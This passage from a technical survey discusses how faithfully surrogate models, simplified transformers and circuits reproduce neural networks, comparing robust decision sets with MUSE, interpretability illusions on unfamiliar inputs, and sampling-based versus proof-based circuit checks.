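They tested the method on a five-layer network with data on bail, school graduation and diabetes. For each topic they fitted the surrogates to one group, such as defendants in one state, then measured fidelity on that group and on another, such as defendants in a second state. MUSE, an earlier method, fits rules only to the original data. Each cell in the table shows fidelity on the first group, then on the second.

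| Data | MUSE | One robust decision set | Several robust decision sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail | 0.75 / 0.59 | 0.64 / 0.61 | 0.82 / 0.77 |
| School | 0.66 / 0.51 | 0.65 / 0.63 | 0.73 / 0.71 |
| Diabetes | 0.79 / 0.61 | 0.73 / 0.69 | 0.84 / 0.78 |

With one decision set, the tradeoff between the two groups varied widely across datasets. On the bail data, the robust set scored 11 percentage points lower than MUSE in the first state and 2 points higher in the second. On the school data, it scored 1 point lower in the first group and 12 points higher in the second. If future cases were split evenly between the groups, MUSE would be better for bail and the robust set for schools, while the two would be almost equal for diabetes.

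Robustness may not be the only cause of the loss on the bail data. Lakkaraju and colleagues attribute the lower fidelity to using a single model. They matched MUSE's size to that of the version with several decision sets, which divides people into subgroups and fits a separate set to each. That version outperformed MUSE on both groups in all three datasets, so there was no trade-off when the surrogate had enough capacity.

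Robust fitting also recovered more of the target's real rules. When the target was a decision set trained on the bail data and both surrogates were fitted to data from the other state, the single robust surrogate shared an average of 6.2 rules with the target, compared with 4.4 for MUSE.

### Simplified models outside their training data

Interpretability researchers have found the same weakness in simplified versions of language models. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers on balanced brackets with 20 bracket types, nested up to ten levels deep. They simplified the vectors that determine which earlier symbols the transformer attends to, keeping only the few directions in which those vectors vary most.

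With only four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original model on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often differed from it. A test set drawn from the same distribution as the training data would not have revealed these differences.

A different simplification, which makes the transformer attend to a single earlier symbol, led to the opposite error. The simplified model matched the original on new patterns but slightly outperformed it on deeper nesting, so an analyst who trusted it would overestimate the original's performance there.

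The effect was weaker on computer code. The simplified models matched the originals less often on programming languages absent from the training data, but deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference. The largest gaps came from precise operations such as repeating an earlier variable name. Simplifying one component cut agreement on repeated names to 75% for Java and as low as 61% for the new languages.

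Friedman and colleagues suggest that including some unfamiliar inputs when choosing the simplification might close part of the gap. They didn't test this, and they note that a feature that matters for unfamiliar inputs may account for little of the variation in the vectors, so the simplification could still drop it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) demonstrates this on a small network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping two directions preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard one stayed at chance until at least four were kept. Adding counterexamples can't help a surrogate that keeps too few directions to represent the feature they reveal.

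### Circuits tested by sampling and by proof

Circuits raise the same problem, because researchers usually judge them by their average agreement with the full model. To run a circuit, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso replaced the output of every component outside it with that component's output on another input. Besides the name-completion circuit, which had trouble with romantic objects, they tested one that predicts the next parameter name in the documentation of a Python function. Seven of its ten worst cases used the same replacement input, which had a parameter called "file", and the circuit tended to predict "file" even though the word wasn't in the original input.

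The largest divergence a test finds depends on the number of samples. For the name-completion circuit, one sample in 1,000 had a divergence above 10.81 and one in 10,000 had one above 12.25, while the maximum in a million samples was 14.64. A test with 1,000 samples would therefore typically have found a maximum near 11.

Sampling can bound a percentile but not the maximum. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso calculate that 1,049 independent samples are enough for an upper bound on the 99th percentile with 95% confidence, and 31,236 for the 99.9th percentile with 99.9% confidence. They propose using worst-case measures to find better circuits but evaluated only existing ones.

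*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses verifiers to find circuits with proofs that cover continuous regions of inputs and continuous ranges of replacement values. It reports substantially stronger guarantees than the usual sampling-based methods provide.

A stronger guarantee may require a larger circuit. Any circuit that matches the model throughout a region also matches it on every sample from that region. So for the same tolerance, the smallest circuit proven to match the model throughout the region is at least as large as the smallest one that passes a sampled test, and it may be much larger. The same trade-off applies to a small tree, except that a circuit can be enlarged to meet the stronger guarantee.

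### Whether unlikely disagreements are worth repairing

The students that learned from noise and unrelated images, and the single robust decision set on the bail data, are the best evidence that fitting disagreements on unlikely inputs wastes a surrogate's capacity. The mixture bound shows how such losses can arise. The two-region network also illustrates this loss, as does the automaton that grew from 7 to 118 states with no measurable gain on ordinary words.

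The evidence on the other side comes mainly from realistic changes in the data. Someone might well ask a surrogate about defendants in a second state or code in a new programming language, and surrogates that matched their targets well on familiar data were much less reliable on these inputs. That reason for adding a leaf doesn't apply to a noise image or an impossible loan applicant. The main question is therefore whether anyone will rely on the surrogate where it disagrees with the network, and we can't answer that from D alone.

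But most of these experiments show only that surrogates fail on unfamiliar inputs, not that refitting on counterexamples repairs them. Friedman and colleagues didn't refit their simplified models, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso didn't repair their circuits. The strongest evidence that refitting can help comes from Lakkaraju and colleagues, who fitted readable surrogates to worst-case inputs and tested them on data about real people from another group. Even so, one of their robust decision sets gained only 2 points on the bail data.

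None of these experiments tested all four oracles on the same surrogate. Dreossi and colleagues compared only samplers, Heo and colleagues compared gradient methods with noise, and Lakkaraju and colleagues used sampling and gradients for different types of surrogate. A fair comparison must give the counterexamples from each oracle the same total weight. Otherwise, a gradient search that returns 1,000 points per round would change the mixture far more than a solver that returns one, and differences between the resulting surrogates could come from the number of counterexamples rather than their quality.
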